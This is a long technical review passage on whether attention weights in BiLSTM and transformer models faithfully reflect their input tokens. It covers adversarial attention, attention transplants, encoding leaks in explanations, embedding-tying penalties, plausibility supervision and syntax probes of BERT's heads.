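Transplanting attention weights can test whether they reflect the input tokens only if the receiving model does not mix information between positions. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, copied the attention weights of a pretrained image model into a new one that learned everything else from scratch. The new model classified 85.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 83.0% without the copied weights and 85.7% for the pretrained model after further training. The benefit does not extend to every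 vision transformer, according to *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026). Where it does occur, it shows that the weights are useful for moving information between parts of an image. But the new model also mixes information between those parts, so the result does not show what each position represents.

### Weights that work only with their own encoder

To produce the adversarial weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new BiLSTM, $a$, against the base model, $b$, with the loss

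$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' class probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the models' attention weights differ more. The constant $\lambda$, here 0.001, sets how much weight training gives to different attention relative to matching predictions.

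On IMDb, the adversarial BiLSTM had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the base model. With its attention weights, the word-by-word model scored 0.700, compared with 0.863 with uniform weights. On SST, the adversarial BiLSTM scored 0.815, but the word-by-word model using its weights scored 0.592, worse than labeling every sentence positive. The adversarial encoder must therefore have placed useful information at positions whose own words carry little.

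Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a defence of ordinary attention, because the alternative weights are worse guides to the words. It is equally a warning about the architecture, because a BiLSTM can separate its attention weights from the informative words with almost no loss of accuracy. The transplant detects this separation when accuracy alone would not, at least on these two datasets. The evidence is weaker on Diabetes, where the adversarial BiLSTM itself scored only 0.690, so some of the drop to 0.503 may reflect a worse model.

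Anemia is the exception, since the adversarial weights did as well there as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the adversary's failure to get far enough away. They measured distance using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_a, \alpha_b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_b \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}), \qquad \bar{\alpha} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_a + \alpha_b)$$

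The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical weights and about 0.693 for weights that share no position. Changing the weights on three words from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives 0.25. The adversarial weights diverged from the originals by an average of 0.576 on Anemia, compared with 0.615 to 0.646 on the other datasets. Records of positive cases tend to contain a few words that indicate the diagnosis, which makes good weights hard to replace. Doubling $\lambda$ raised the divergence to 0.666, but the adversary's F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.895.

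This explains only part of the result, because 0.576 is still a large difference. Two very different sets of weights gave almost the same score, 0.931 and 0.932. A discharge summary of about 2,000 tokens may mention the same condition several times, and weight on any of those mentions would then be enough. So a good transplant score can show that the weights fall on enough informative words, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words rather than others.

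### Context that enters through the weights

The word-by-word model's vectors carry no context, but its attention weights do, because the BiLSTM that set them processed the whole text. This context can legitimately help the model. A model that scores each word alone must give "good" the same score in "a good film" and "a good friend came along", whereas a BiLSTM can give more weight to the "good" that describes the film.

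The same freedom could let the BiLSTM encode the review's sentiment in its attention weights. Suppose it put most of its weight on full stops in positive reviews and on commas in negative ones. The word-by-word model, trained with these weights, would learn that a full stop means "positive" and score well, although punctuation carries no information about the film.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define this problem for methods that select some of the words and hide the rest. A selection is *encoding* if, for some selections that actually occur,

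$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

Here $x_v = a$ means that the words at positions $v$ are $a$, and $E_v = 1$ means that the method selected exactly those positions. If the two probabilities of the label $y$ differ, the selection itself carries information about $y$ that the words do not. In one of their examples, a reviewer writes that their day was terrible but the film was "not great". A method could use "not great" to recognise a bad review, then select "terrible" because it signals a bad review more strongly. The selection would look convincing even though "terrible" describes the reviewer's day.

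Such codes do arise when the selector and the model that predicts from its selections are trained together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that passed on a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and the predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96% accuracy. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives a hand-picked example in which the selector chose only a full stop from a favourable beer review, and the predictor output "positive".

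The BiLSTM was not trained together with the word-by-word model. Its training favored weights that suited its own output layer, so a code that the word-by-word model could use would have arisen only by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, measured the difference that joint training makes. They tried to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. When the selector and classifier were trained together, the predictions were correct for 59.7% of SST sentences and 69.1% of IMDb reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. For the method of Jain and colleagues, which trains the classifier separately, the figures were 52.2% and 54.2%.

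The leak in the transplant may be even smaller, because the word-by-word model has no position vectors and so has no information about where in the text a weight falls. But attention weights are graded and can carry more information than a list of selected positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not test for a leak.

In a similar experiment, Treviso and Martins (*The Explanation Game*, 2020) gave a simple linear classifier only the ten words of each IMDb review that had the largest attention weights in a recurrent model. It got 89.5% of the labels right, compared with 66.7% from ten random words and 89.0% from the full review. It is hard to tell whether the ten words did slightly better than the full review because attention had removed distracting words or because the choice of words leaked information about the label.

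One remedy is to prevent the model that reads the selected words from learning a code. Jethani and colleagues train this model on random selections and use the real ones only in testing. The equivalent here would be to train the word-by-word model with random weights and impose the BiLSTM's weights afterwards. It then could not learn that full stops mean "positive". The selection of "terrible" would still mislead it, however, and Puli and colleagues prove that a score of this kind can rank a selection that encodes the label above one that encodes nothing.

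In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) show the selected words only during training, not at test time. They trained "student" models to reproduce a BERT classifier's decisions on 1,000 film reviews, some with the classifier's most attended words marked, and then tested them on unmarked reviews. Students trained with the attention marks matched 93.9% of the decisions, and students trained without any marks matched 91.5%. Marks that only encoded the decision, by highlighting the start of positive reviews and the next stretch of negative ones, lowered the figure to 82.8%. The test reviews had no marks that could leak the decision, so attention's advantage here makes it more likely that the transplant's gains are also at least partly genuine. However, in a small trial with 30 people as the students, marking the attended words had no significant advantage over marking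 random ones.

### How much attention varies between training runs

A comparison of attention weights between two models needs to allow for chance differences between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same BiLSTM from eight random seeds and compared the attention weights with those of the base model. The weights hardly changed on SST but varied widely on Diabetes for patients without the disease, perhaps because these patients' summaries contain no particular word to single out. Very different weights for such a patient are therefore weak evidence that anyone has manipulated the model, or that replacing its embeddings has changed what it does.

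Their appendix allows a rough estimate of normal variation. With $\lambda$ set to 0, the new BiLSTM was trained only to match the base model's predictions, with no reward for attending differently. The average divergence between the two models' attention was still 0.043 on IMDb, 0.056 on Anemia, 0.075 on SST and 0.098 on Diabetes. If a BERT model and a GloVe model differed by 0.09, that would be normal on a task like Diabetes but about twice the normal variation on one like IMDb.

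Agreement between seeds shows which attention weights ordinary training tends to produce, but not that the task requires them. With suitable values of $\lambda$, the adversarial models scored about as well as the base models on the four datasets while using different weights, with average divergences of 0.405 to 0.514.

In transformers, the baseline also has to account for similar heads appearing in different positions across training runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times each from different seeds and matched every head with the most similar head in the same layer of each other run. In an eight-layer model, the average cosine similarity of the matched attention weights was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5, and it fell further with longer prompts. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability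 in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token emerge at about the same point in training across seeds, but not in the same positions. Comparing the third head of layer 5 in two models could therefore show a difference only because the matching head is elsewhere in the second model.

### When uniform weights do just as well

Before any of these tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the BiLSTM with uniform weights to find out which tasks needed attention. Apart from the large loss on Diabetes, F1 fell by 0.039 on Anemia and 0.023 on IMDb, but by less than 0.01 on SST, 20 Newsgroups and AG News. They dropped the two news datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. Jain and Wallace found some of the weakest agreement between attention and gradients on 20 Newsgroups, so part of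 their evidence comes from a task where learned attention weights barely improved F1.

The uniform model is retrained, however, so its encoder can adapt. On Diabetes, the BiLSTM with uniform weights scored 0.706, almost the same as the 0.699 of the word-by-word model with learned attention. Uniform weights give each word in a summary of average length about 0.05% of the total, and without an encoder the signal from the informative words is nearly lost. A BiLSTM can compensate by strengthening that signal or spreading it over many positions. Good results with uniform weights can therefore come from the encoder mixing information across words, and they do not prove that a model trained with attention ignores its weights.

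To predict the ratings of "some", Schuster and colleagues compared attention pooling with the BiLSTM's final state. A uniform average of the same hidden states would have been a more informative comparison. If it predicted the ratings equally well, the model would not have needed to weight "some" heavily, and it would matter much less that the weight stayed heavy in the GloVe rerun.

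## Training hidden states to stay close to their word embeddings

A classifier without an encoder cannot mix information between words, but it also cannot use their order. As a compromise, Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, kept the BiLSTM but changed its training so that each hidden state would retain more information about its own word and could still draw on the others.

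### Giving the network a reason to keep each word

A text classifier learns only from the label of the whole text. If "terrible" shows that a review is hostile, the loss is the same whether that information is stored in the hidden state at "terrible", at the next full stop or at every position. Tutek and Šnajder suspected that attention weights had proved poor guides to the words because there was no word-level objective. Tutek's later thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling* (2022), describes two ways a hidden state can lose information about its word. Information from neighbouring positions can drown it out, or the network's gates can erase it.

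The simplest remedy is to put the word's embedding $e_t$ back after the encoder has run. If $r_t$ is the BiLSTM's output at position $t$, the new hidden state either joins the two vectors end to end or adds them:

$$h_t = [r_t;\, e_t] \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_t = r_t + e_t$$

Another remedy, which Tutek and Šnajder call *tying*, leaves the BiLSTM as it is and adds a penalty to the training loss for the distance between each hidden state and its embedding:

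$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert_2^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\delta = 0$ the model is an ordinary BiLSTM, and as $\delta$ grows, the hidden states approach static vectors. Tutek's thesis keeps the embeddings fixed during training. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its vectors towards zero.

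The last remedy borrows BERT's training task. The model selects 15% of the tokens at random and hides them, replaces them with other words or leaves them unchanged. The same BiLSTM reads the altered text and has to predict the original word at each selected position:

$$P(x_t = w) = \frac{\exp(\hat{h}_t^\top e_w)}{\sum_v \exp(\hat{h}_t^\top e_v)}$$

The hidden state $\hat{h}_t$ comes from the altered text, and $e_w$ is the embedding of word $w$. To predict well, the model must produce a hidden state that points towards the embedding of the correct word. But when that word is masked, the model has to infer it from its neighbours, so the task rewards mixing in information from other words as well as retaining information about the input word.

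### What happens when the weights change

Tutek and Šnajder trained their models on five of the datasets from the earlier debate. They kept each trained network fixed and either shuffled its attention weights across positions or made them uniform. They left out a sixth dataset, Diabetes, because every change to the weights reduced F1 to zero. The table gives F1 in percent with the learned weights, averaged over five training runs, and the change after shuffling in brackets.

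| Dataset | Ordinary BiLSTM | Embedding joined on | Distance penalty | Masked-word task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.3 (−28.2) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDb | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

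The distance penalty lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points, but it made the predictions depend much more on which tokens received the attention weight. It had the same effect on all five datasets when the attention layer scored hidden states with a dot product instead of a small network. The masked-word task was less reliable. With dot-product scores on SST and IMDb, shuffling the attention weights hurt the model trained with this task slightly less than it hurt the ordinary BiLSTM.

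The reason for the difference lies in what each hidden state contributes. Because the weights add up to 1, the output score is a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would get on their own:

$$W\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(W h_t + b)$$

If every hidden state alone leads to the same prediction, the distribution of attention weights makes no difference to it. Tutek and Šnajder found that the ordinary BiLSTM came close to this. In an example from SST, the hidden states of most words, including neutral ones, each gave nearly the same probability as the full model. Across the AG News texts, a single hidden state gave the model's prediction an average probability of 0.89. With the distance penalty, the average fell to 0.62, nearer to the 0.5 expected from a word that gives no information about the topic.

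The falls in F1 somewhat exaggerate the change. On Anemia, the F1 of one penalised model with dot-product scores fell from 91.0 to zero when its attention weights were made uniform, because it no longer identified any positive cases. The records average over 1,900 tokens, so if uninformative words even slightly favour the negative class, spreading the weight over all of them can make the model classify every record as negative. Tutek's thesis therefore adds the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. Across several kinds of recurrent network, the remedies lowered the F1 measured after a change of weights by an average of 0.14 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and raised the Brier score, where higher is worse, by 0.07.

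The remedies are less effective in models with more layers. On 20 Newsgroups, uniform attention weights lowered the ordinary BiLSTM's score by 9.8 points with one layer, by 0.9 with two and not at all with three. With the distance penalty, the drop on IMDb was 56.2 points with one layer, 51.2 with two and 7.6 with three. Tutek and Šnajder regard these results as preliminary because they did not tune the deeper models. If the results hold, the two-layer BiLSTM in the study of "some" was probably less sensitive to its attention weights than the single-layer models used in most of this debate.

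### Retaining a word is not the same as using it

To check whether the remedies worked as intended, Tutek and Šnajder estimated the *mutual information* between embeddings and hidden states, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They sorted the embeddings and the hidden states into 1,000 clusters each and compared the cluster labels. For frequent words in SST, the estimate was 2.3 for the ordinary BiLSTM, 3.7 with the masked-word task, 4.9 with the distance penalty and 5.1 when the model added the embedding to the BiLSTM's output.

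Adding the embedding retains the word best by this measure. Yet Tutek and Šnajder report that models that added the embedding responded to changed weights much like models that concatenated it, and these hardly differed from the ordinary BiLSTM except on 20 Newsgroups. So a hidden state can fully contain its own word while the attention weights matter as little as before.

The formula for joining shows how this can happen. If the output layer gives the BiLSTM's half of the vector the weights $\theta_1$ and the embedding's half $\theta_2$, then each hidden state contributes

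$$\theta^\top h_t = \theta_1^\top r_t + \theta_2^\top e_t$$

Nothing in the training prevents $\theta_2$ from being close to zero. The attention layer can ignore the embedding in the same way when it computes its scores.

The distance penalty does more because it also limits what else the hidden state can contain. But even a small departure from the embedding can determine the outcome. Suppose a word's embedding is (1, 0) and its hidden state is (1, 0.1), where the 0.1 comes from a neighbouring word. The squared distance is only 0.01. If the output layer multiplies the two numbers by 0.2 and 20, the score is 0.2 + 2 = 2.2, of which 2 comes from the neighbour. Keeping the hidden state close to the embedding makes this harder to learn, since it requires large weights in the later layers, but does not rule it out.

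A more direct test would compare the attention weights with each word's influence on the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder do not report such a test, but Mohankumar and colleagues do for a different method, a conicity penalty that pushes the hidden states of a text apart instead of pulling each towards its embedding. With this penalty, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.80 to 0.89 on IMDb, from 0.72 to 0.96 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.16 to 0.70 on bAbI 2, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

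*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) also applied the distance penalty, to a BiLSTM with GloVe vectors and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and measured how well four saliency methods agreed with one another. On SST, the average correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.86 for the BiLSTM and from 0.28 to 0.60 for DistilBERT, with almost no change in F1. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that methods can agree and still be wrong. Saliency methods like these give identical scores when a prediction is a sum of separate contributions from each word, so the higher agreement may mean the penalty brought the models closer to such a sum. That would fit with less mixing of information between words, but attention was not among the methods they compared.

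### A control with adjustable strength

The distance penalty lets researchers vary how much of each word the hidden states retain while keeping the same data, input vectors and architecture. Replacing BERT's vectors with GloVe's does not control this retention, and removing the encoder removes all context. With the penalty, the attention weights mattered much more while accuracy barely changed, so reading words in context does not necessarily make the effect of attention as weak as it is in ordinary BiLSTMs. The results for joined embeddings also show that the word's presence is not enough to strengthen this effect, and that each hidden state must also contain less context.

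The penalty could also be used to test the pattern Schuster and colleagues found for "of". At full strength, every "of" in an utterance would get the same weight, as it would without an encoder. At lower strengths, the BiLSTM could still distinguish the "of" in "some of" from the others. Training models at several strengths would show how close the hidden states can come to the embeddings before the extra weight on that "of" disappears. The penalty would have to tie the hidden states to vectors from before BERT's first layer, since BERT's output vectors already contain context. Like the GloVe rerun, this experiment would give only indirect evidence about the original model.

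### Agreement with human readers

Tutek and Šnajder define attention as *faithful* if it falls on the words that a human reader would consider relevant to the decision. This definition combines two properties that other researchers separate. More commonly, an explanation is called faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and *plausible* if it makes sense to people. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2021) explains how the two can conflict on SNLI, where words about animals and the outdoors are much more common when one sentence follows from the other. If a model exploits this shortcut, a faithful heat map will highlight words that look irrelevant to a reader.

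Tutek later measured plausibility separately, as the share of attention on words from a list of positive and negative terms. The distance penalty raised this share from about 25% to 38% on SST and from 26% to 46% on IMDb. Joining the embedding to the hidden state also raised it, to 34% on SST and 38% on IMDb, although it did little to make an LSTM's predictions depend on the weights. A heat map can therefore look more sensible without readers learning much more about the model from it. In the study by Mohankumar and colleagues, human raters preferred the heat maps from the modified models for 72% of Yelp reviews, but they saw only the text, the maps and the predictions, so they could not judge what the model had used.

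*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* pursues plausibility as a goal in itself. It trains BiLSTM classifiers with an extra loss on the attention weights, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$, and compares three versions of this loss. The first is the entropy of the weights, and minimizing it concentrates attention on a few words. The second rewards overlap with the words that people highlighted as reasons for the label. The third pulls the weights towards a map built mainly from nouns, verbs and adjectives.

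All three methods could bring the weights closer to human highlights, though not on every dataset. Training on the highlights worked on hate speech, restaurant reviews and sentence pairs, but it lowered accuracy on the pairs. The paper attributes this drop to the annotators of those pairs being told not to mark words that both sentences shared. Results with the entropy term were sensitive to its strength. For a pair of sentences about children lying on a rug, a strong setting left weight only on "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other.

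None of these terms constrains the hidden states. A model can learn to put its attention on "terrible", as people would, while the hidden state at that word summarises the whole review. The study also found that BiLSTMs with three or five layers gave less plausible attention with every term. The study suggests that deeper encoders suppress the information that distinguishes one token from another, which is similar to Tutek and Šnajder's diagnosis.

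Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether supervising attention changes what a transformer relies on. They trained a transformer on SST so that its top-layer attention would match human highlights. The chance that a highlighted word received more attention than an unhighlighted one rose from 36% to 79%. For ALTI, a method that traces information through all the layers, the figure rose only from 59% to 65%, and for DecompX, another such method, it did not rise. They conclude that the model satisfied the new loss in the top layer but still used other words in the lower layers. When they supervised a measure that combines attention across layers, and forced the model to match the highlights closely, the ALTI figure reached 88%, but F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1.

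Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, found that supervising attention with random words often improved classification as much as using human highlights. Explanations from SHAP, another saliency method, changed little in either case. But human highlights helped more when the training data contained a misleading shortcut. In one experiment, they altered the punctuation in three quarters of 500 film reviews, so that positive ones had only exclamation marks and negative ones only question marks. On unaltered reviews, BERT then scored an F1 of 0.55 without supervision, 0.57 with random words and 0.83 with human highlights. The SHAP explanations did not reflect this improvement, so a saliency method can also miss a real change in what a model relies on.

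## GloVe vectors in a test of BERT's attention to syntax

Most of the experiments so far test whether attention explains a classifier's decision. Clark and colleagues instead wanted to find out how much grammatical information BERT's self-attention contains, whether or not BERT uses it for a particular prediction. They also used GloVe, without replacing BERT's vectors, to help show how much a classifier can work out about grammar from the words alone, and therefore how much the attention weights add.

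### What single heads pick out

Dependency grammar links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "Chris ate the cookies", "the" depends on "cookies", and "cookies", the direct object, depends on "ate". Linguists call the word that another word depends on its *head*, but this section uses *parent* to avoid confusion with attention heads.

Clark and colleagues ran Wall Street Journal sentences with known dependencies through the smaller BERT. They treated each of its 144 attention heads as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the largest attention weight, excluding marker tokens. They tested predictions from a word to its parent and from the parent to the word. The baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word to the right, using the best distance for each relation. The table gives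 the accuracy in percent for some relations.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "the" in "the cookies" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | "cookies" in "ate the cookies" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | "were" in "were eaten" | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | "table" in "on the table" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | "film" in "film review" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
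| Subject | "Chris" in "Chris ate" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Different heads do well on different relations, but no head does well overall. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head is no better than always guessing the next word. In nearly all the relations that Clark and colleagues list, the best head links a word to its parent, not the parent to the word. They suggest this is because a word has only one parent but may have several dependents.

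Picking the best of 144 heads in two directions could produce some high scores by luck. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis on the larger BERT with different sentences, and the best heads found 86.4% of direct objects and 96.3% of determiners. In a BERT with random weights, the best of the 384 heads found only about 13% of either relation, so luck explains very little of the high scores.

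They also tried to build complete sentence trees from the weights of single heads, but the results were barely better than linking every word to its neighbour. *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (2021) accordingly calls the evidence from such studies "convincing but incomplete". *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) reports that a single head often captures only one subtype of a relation, so even one relation may need several heads.

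### Two probes that combine the heads

Since the grammatical information is spread over many heads, Clark and colleagues trained classifiers, or *probes*, to combine them. BERT itself stays fixed. The simpler probe uses only attention weights. For each word $j$, it gives every other word $i$ a probability of being its parent:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\Big)$$

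Here $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight that head $k$ puts on word $j$ when it computes the output for word $i$, and $\alpha^k_{ji}$ is the weight in the other direction. The probe learns only $w_k$ and $u_k$ for each head, 288 numbers in all.

This probe has to trust each head equally for every pair of words. The head that links determiners to their nouns counts as much when the word is "cookies" as when it is "the". The second probe removes this restriction by letting the importance of each head depend on the two words:

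$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} W_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\,\alpha^k_{ij} + U_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\,\alpha^k_{ji}\Big)$$

The GloVe vectors of the two words are $v_i$ and $v_j$, and $\oplus$ joins them end to end. $W_k$ and $U_k$ are now rows of learned numbers that turn the joined vector into a weight for head $k$, while the GloVe vectors stay fixed too. For "the" and "cat", the probe can put most of its weight on the determiner head.

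The scores below are the percentages of words for which each method found the right parent.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Always choose the next word to the right | 26 |
| GloVe, with attention from a BERT whose other weights are random | 30 |
| GloVe and the distance between the words | 58 |
| BERT's attention alone | 61 |
| BERT's attention and GloVe | 77 |

A small neural network that receives the two GloVe vectors and the distance between the words scores 58. Many dependencies are easy to guess from this information. For instance, a determiner usually has a noun shortly after it. Attention alone scores only 3 points higher, but attention combined with GloVe scores 19 points higher.

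Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why the first comparison can mislead. If $B$ is a baseline such as static embeddings and $R$ is the representation under study, researchers often report the difference on the left when they want the one on the right:

$$\mathrm{Perf}(R) - \mathrm{Perf}(B) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Perf}(B, R) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

$\mathrm{Perf}$ is the performance of a probe given the inputs in brackets. The left-hand difference penalises $R$ for lacking anything that $B$ provides. Attention weights do not directly record which words they connect, so attention alone is at a disadvantage against GloVe. The right-hand difference measures only what $R$ adds to $B$.

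The 19 points only approximate this second quantity, because the network that scored 58 received distances explicitly and had a hidden layer, while the probe that scored 77 had neither. Some of the distance information probably reaches the probe through attention, since four of BERT's heads put more than half their weight on the previous token and five on the next. A cleaner test would add only the attention weights to the network that already had words and distances.

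A trained probe might learn the grammar by itself from its training sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) addresses this problem with tasks that only the probe could have learned. To check for it, Clark and colleagues kept BERT's pretrained word and position vectors, randomised its other weights, and trained the same kind of probe on the resulting attention. It scored 30, which shows that a probe of this kind needs attention from a trained network to reach 77.

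It does not show that GloVe contains little grammatical information, because the formula allows GloVe to act only through attention. If every attention weight in a sentence were equal, the sum in the formula would reduce to

$$a^\top v_i + b^\top v_j$$

for some learned vectors $a$ and $b$. The second term is the same for every candidate $i$, so it has no effect on the choice. The probe would rank the candidates in the same order for every word in the sentence, which is a hopeless way to find parents. Random attention need not be exactly equal, but the example shows why 58 is the better estimate of what words and distances provide.

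### How this differs from the static-embedding control

The static-embedding control retrains a model on GloVe vectors, which produces new attention weights. The probe instead uses attention weights from the original BERT, which computes them from hidden states that mix information across tokens. The GloVe vectors go only into a separate classifier, along with those weights, so the probe doesn't remove any of the mixing.

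Schuster and colleagues took a match between their GloVe and BERT models as support for their reading of the weights, whereas the important result for Clark and colleagues is how much attention adds to GloVe. If adding attention had left the score at 58, the natural conclusion would have been that BERT's attention held no further grammatical information, not that it faithfully reflected the words.

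### What the links imply about the positions

The accuracies of single heads matter more than the probe scores for judging whether attention weights reflect the input tokens. The head that finds direct objects is in layer 8, so seven layers have already mixed its input vectors, which is why Brunner and colleagues object to reading its links as links between words.

Yet the links mostly join the right positions. If BERT had moved the information about each verb to an unrelated position, a head that attends to verbs would put its weight there, and the evaluation would count the guess as wrong because it matches each position to the word originally there. An accuracy of 86.8% would be very surprising if positions generally no longer held information about their original words.

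Clark and colleagues also found a head in layer 5 that works over longer distances, linking a mention of a person or thing to an earlier one, such as "she" to a name. The head chose a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Always choosing the nearest mention was correct 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was correct 52% of the time. A general preference for nearby positions cannot explain the head's accuracy.

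However, the accuracies depend only on which word receives the most weight, not on how much it receives. If a head put 0.6 on the separator token, 0.2 on the verb and less on every other word, the evaluation would still count the verb as the head's prediction. This could realistically happen, because BERT's middle layers put a lot of attention on the separator.

A correct link is also little evidence of what information passes along it. The keys that set the weights and the values that make up the output can draw on different parts of a hidden state. Suppose the hidden state at "ate" is (1, 3), where the 1 marks a verb and the 3 holds information from "Chris". If the key depends only on the first number and the value only on the second, the position of "cookies" can put nearly all its weight on "ate" but receive only information about "Chris". The link would be grammatically correct, but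 the token reading would be wrong about what the head passes on.

*Telling BERT's full story* found that, for 90% of BERT's heads, attention weights had a correlation of more than 0.85 with the influence of the hidden states that the head received. Their correlation with the influence of the original input tokens was below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. These are averages over all kinds of words, so the correlation may be higher for heads that specialise in grammar. Still, a weight in a deep layer is often a poor guide to which words' information a head receives, even though it is a good guide to the position the head draws on.

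Hewitt and colleagues studied RoBERTa, a model much like BERT, and separated what a word's static embedding reveals about its part of speech from what the context adds. In deeper layers, the information from the static embedding became harder to read from the hidden states, while the information added by context remained available. A deep hidden state may therefore describe a word's role in the sentence better than the word itself.

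Some evidence suggests that the words matter to the links as well. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover dependencies from the hidden states of five models. Relations were harder to recover when the two words were far apart and when the parents in that relation had very diverse embeddings. They conjecture that it is difficult for attention heads to link words to such varied parents. If so, the heads depend partly on the content of the parent, not just on a label such as "verb". But the study measured hidden states, not attention weights, so this remains a conjecture.

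### Whether a model uses the links

Clark and colleagues said that a head which learns a grammatical relation is worth knowing about even if the model does not always use it for predictions. Testing whether the model uses it requires intervening in the model by changing the attention. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that only 19% used methods that intervene in the model.

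Timkey and Linzen (2026) are a recent exception. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, they studied four attention heads in GPT-2 small that link verbs to their subjects. They used 48 sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. They scored the model's preference between the two endings on a scale where 1 matches its preference after "The flower is" and 0 matches its preference after "The bed is".

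The unaltered model averaged 0.94. When Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to put all their attention weight on "bed" at the verb, the average fell only to 0.72, so the model still favoured endings that fit the flower. The four heads did not have a significantly larger effect than four random ones by this measure, but they did by a second measure, which compared the probabilities of all possible next words.

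Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject is available elsewhere in the network. "Bed" comes after "flower", so mixing may have already added information about the flower to the hidden state of "bed", and forcing a head to attend to "bed" may not cut that information off. The other 140 heads can also still draw on "flower" directly. The small effect is therefore evidence that these heads alone don't determine the subject, but it doesn't show that they contribute nothing.

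Attention between grammatically related words may matter more while a model is learning. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT with a penalty on such attention. After 100,000 training steps, these models ranked the grammatical sentence higher in 67% of test pairs, compared with 74% for ordinary BERT and 50% for guessing. Rewarding such attention instead did not improve grammar and made models worse at filling in missing words.

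This is better evidence that the links matter than the accuracy of heads in a finished model is. But the penalty discourages attention between two positions regardless of what their vectors contain, so it blocks both the words themselves and any context stored there. The loss of grammatical ability shows that BERT benefits from connecting those positions during training, but not which information from them is useful.

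## Following tokens through the layers of the same model

To find out which words' information passes between two positions, researchers have to account for how the earlier layers mix information across tokens. The static-embedding control avoids this mixing by changing the vectors, but its results then apply to a different model. Other methods keep the trained model and estimate how much each token or position contributes to its internal vectors.

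### Attention in the first layer

The first layer needs no such correction because its attention weights still fall on single tokens. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues used this property in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) to study GPT-2's first layer from its learned parameters alone.

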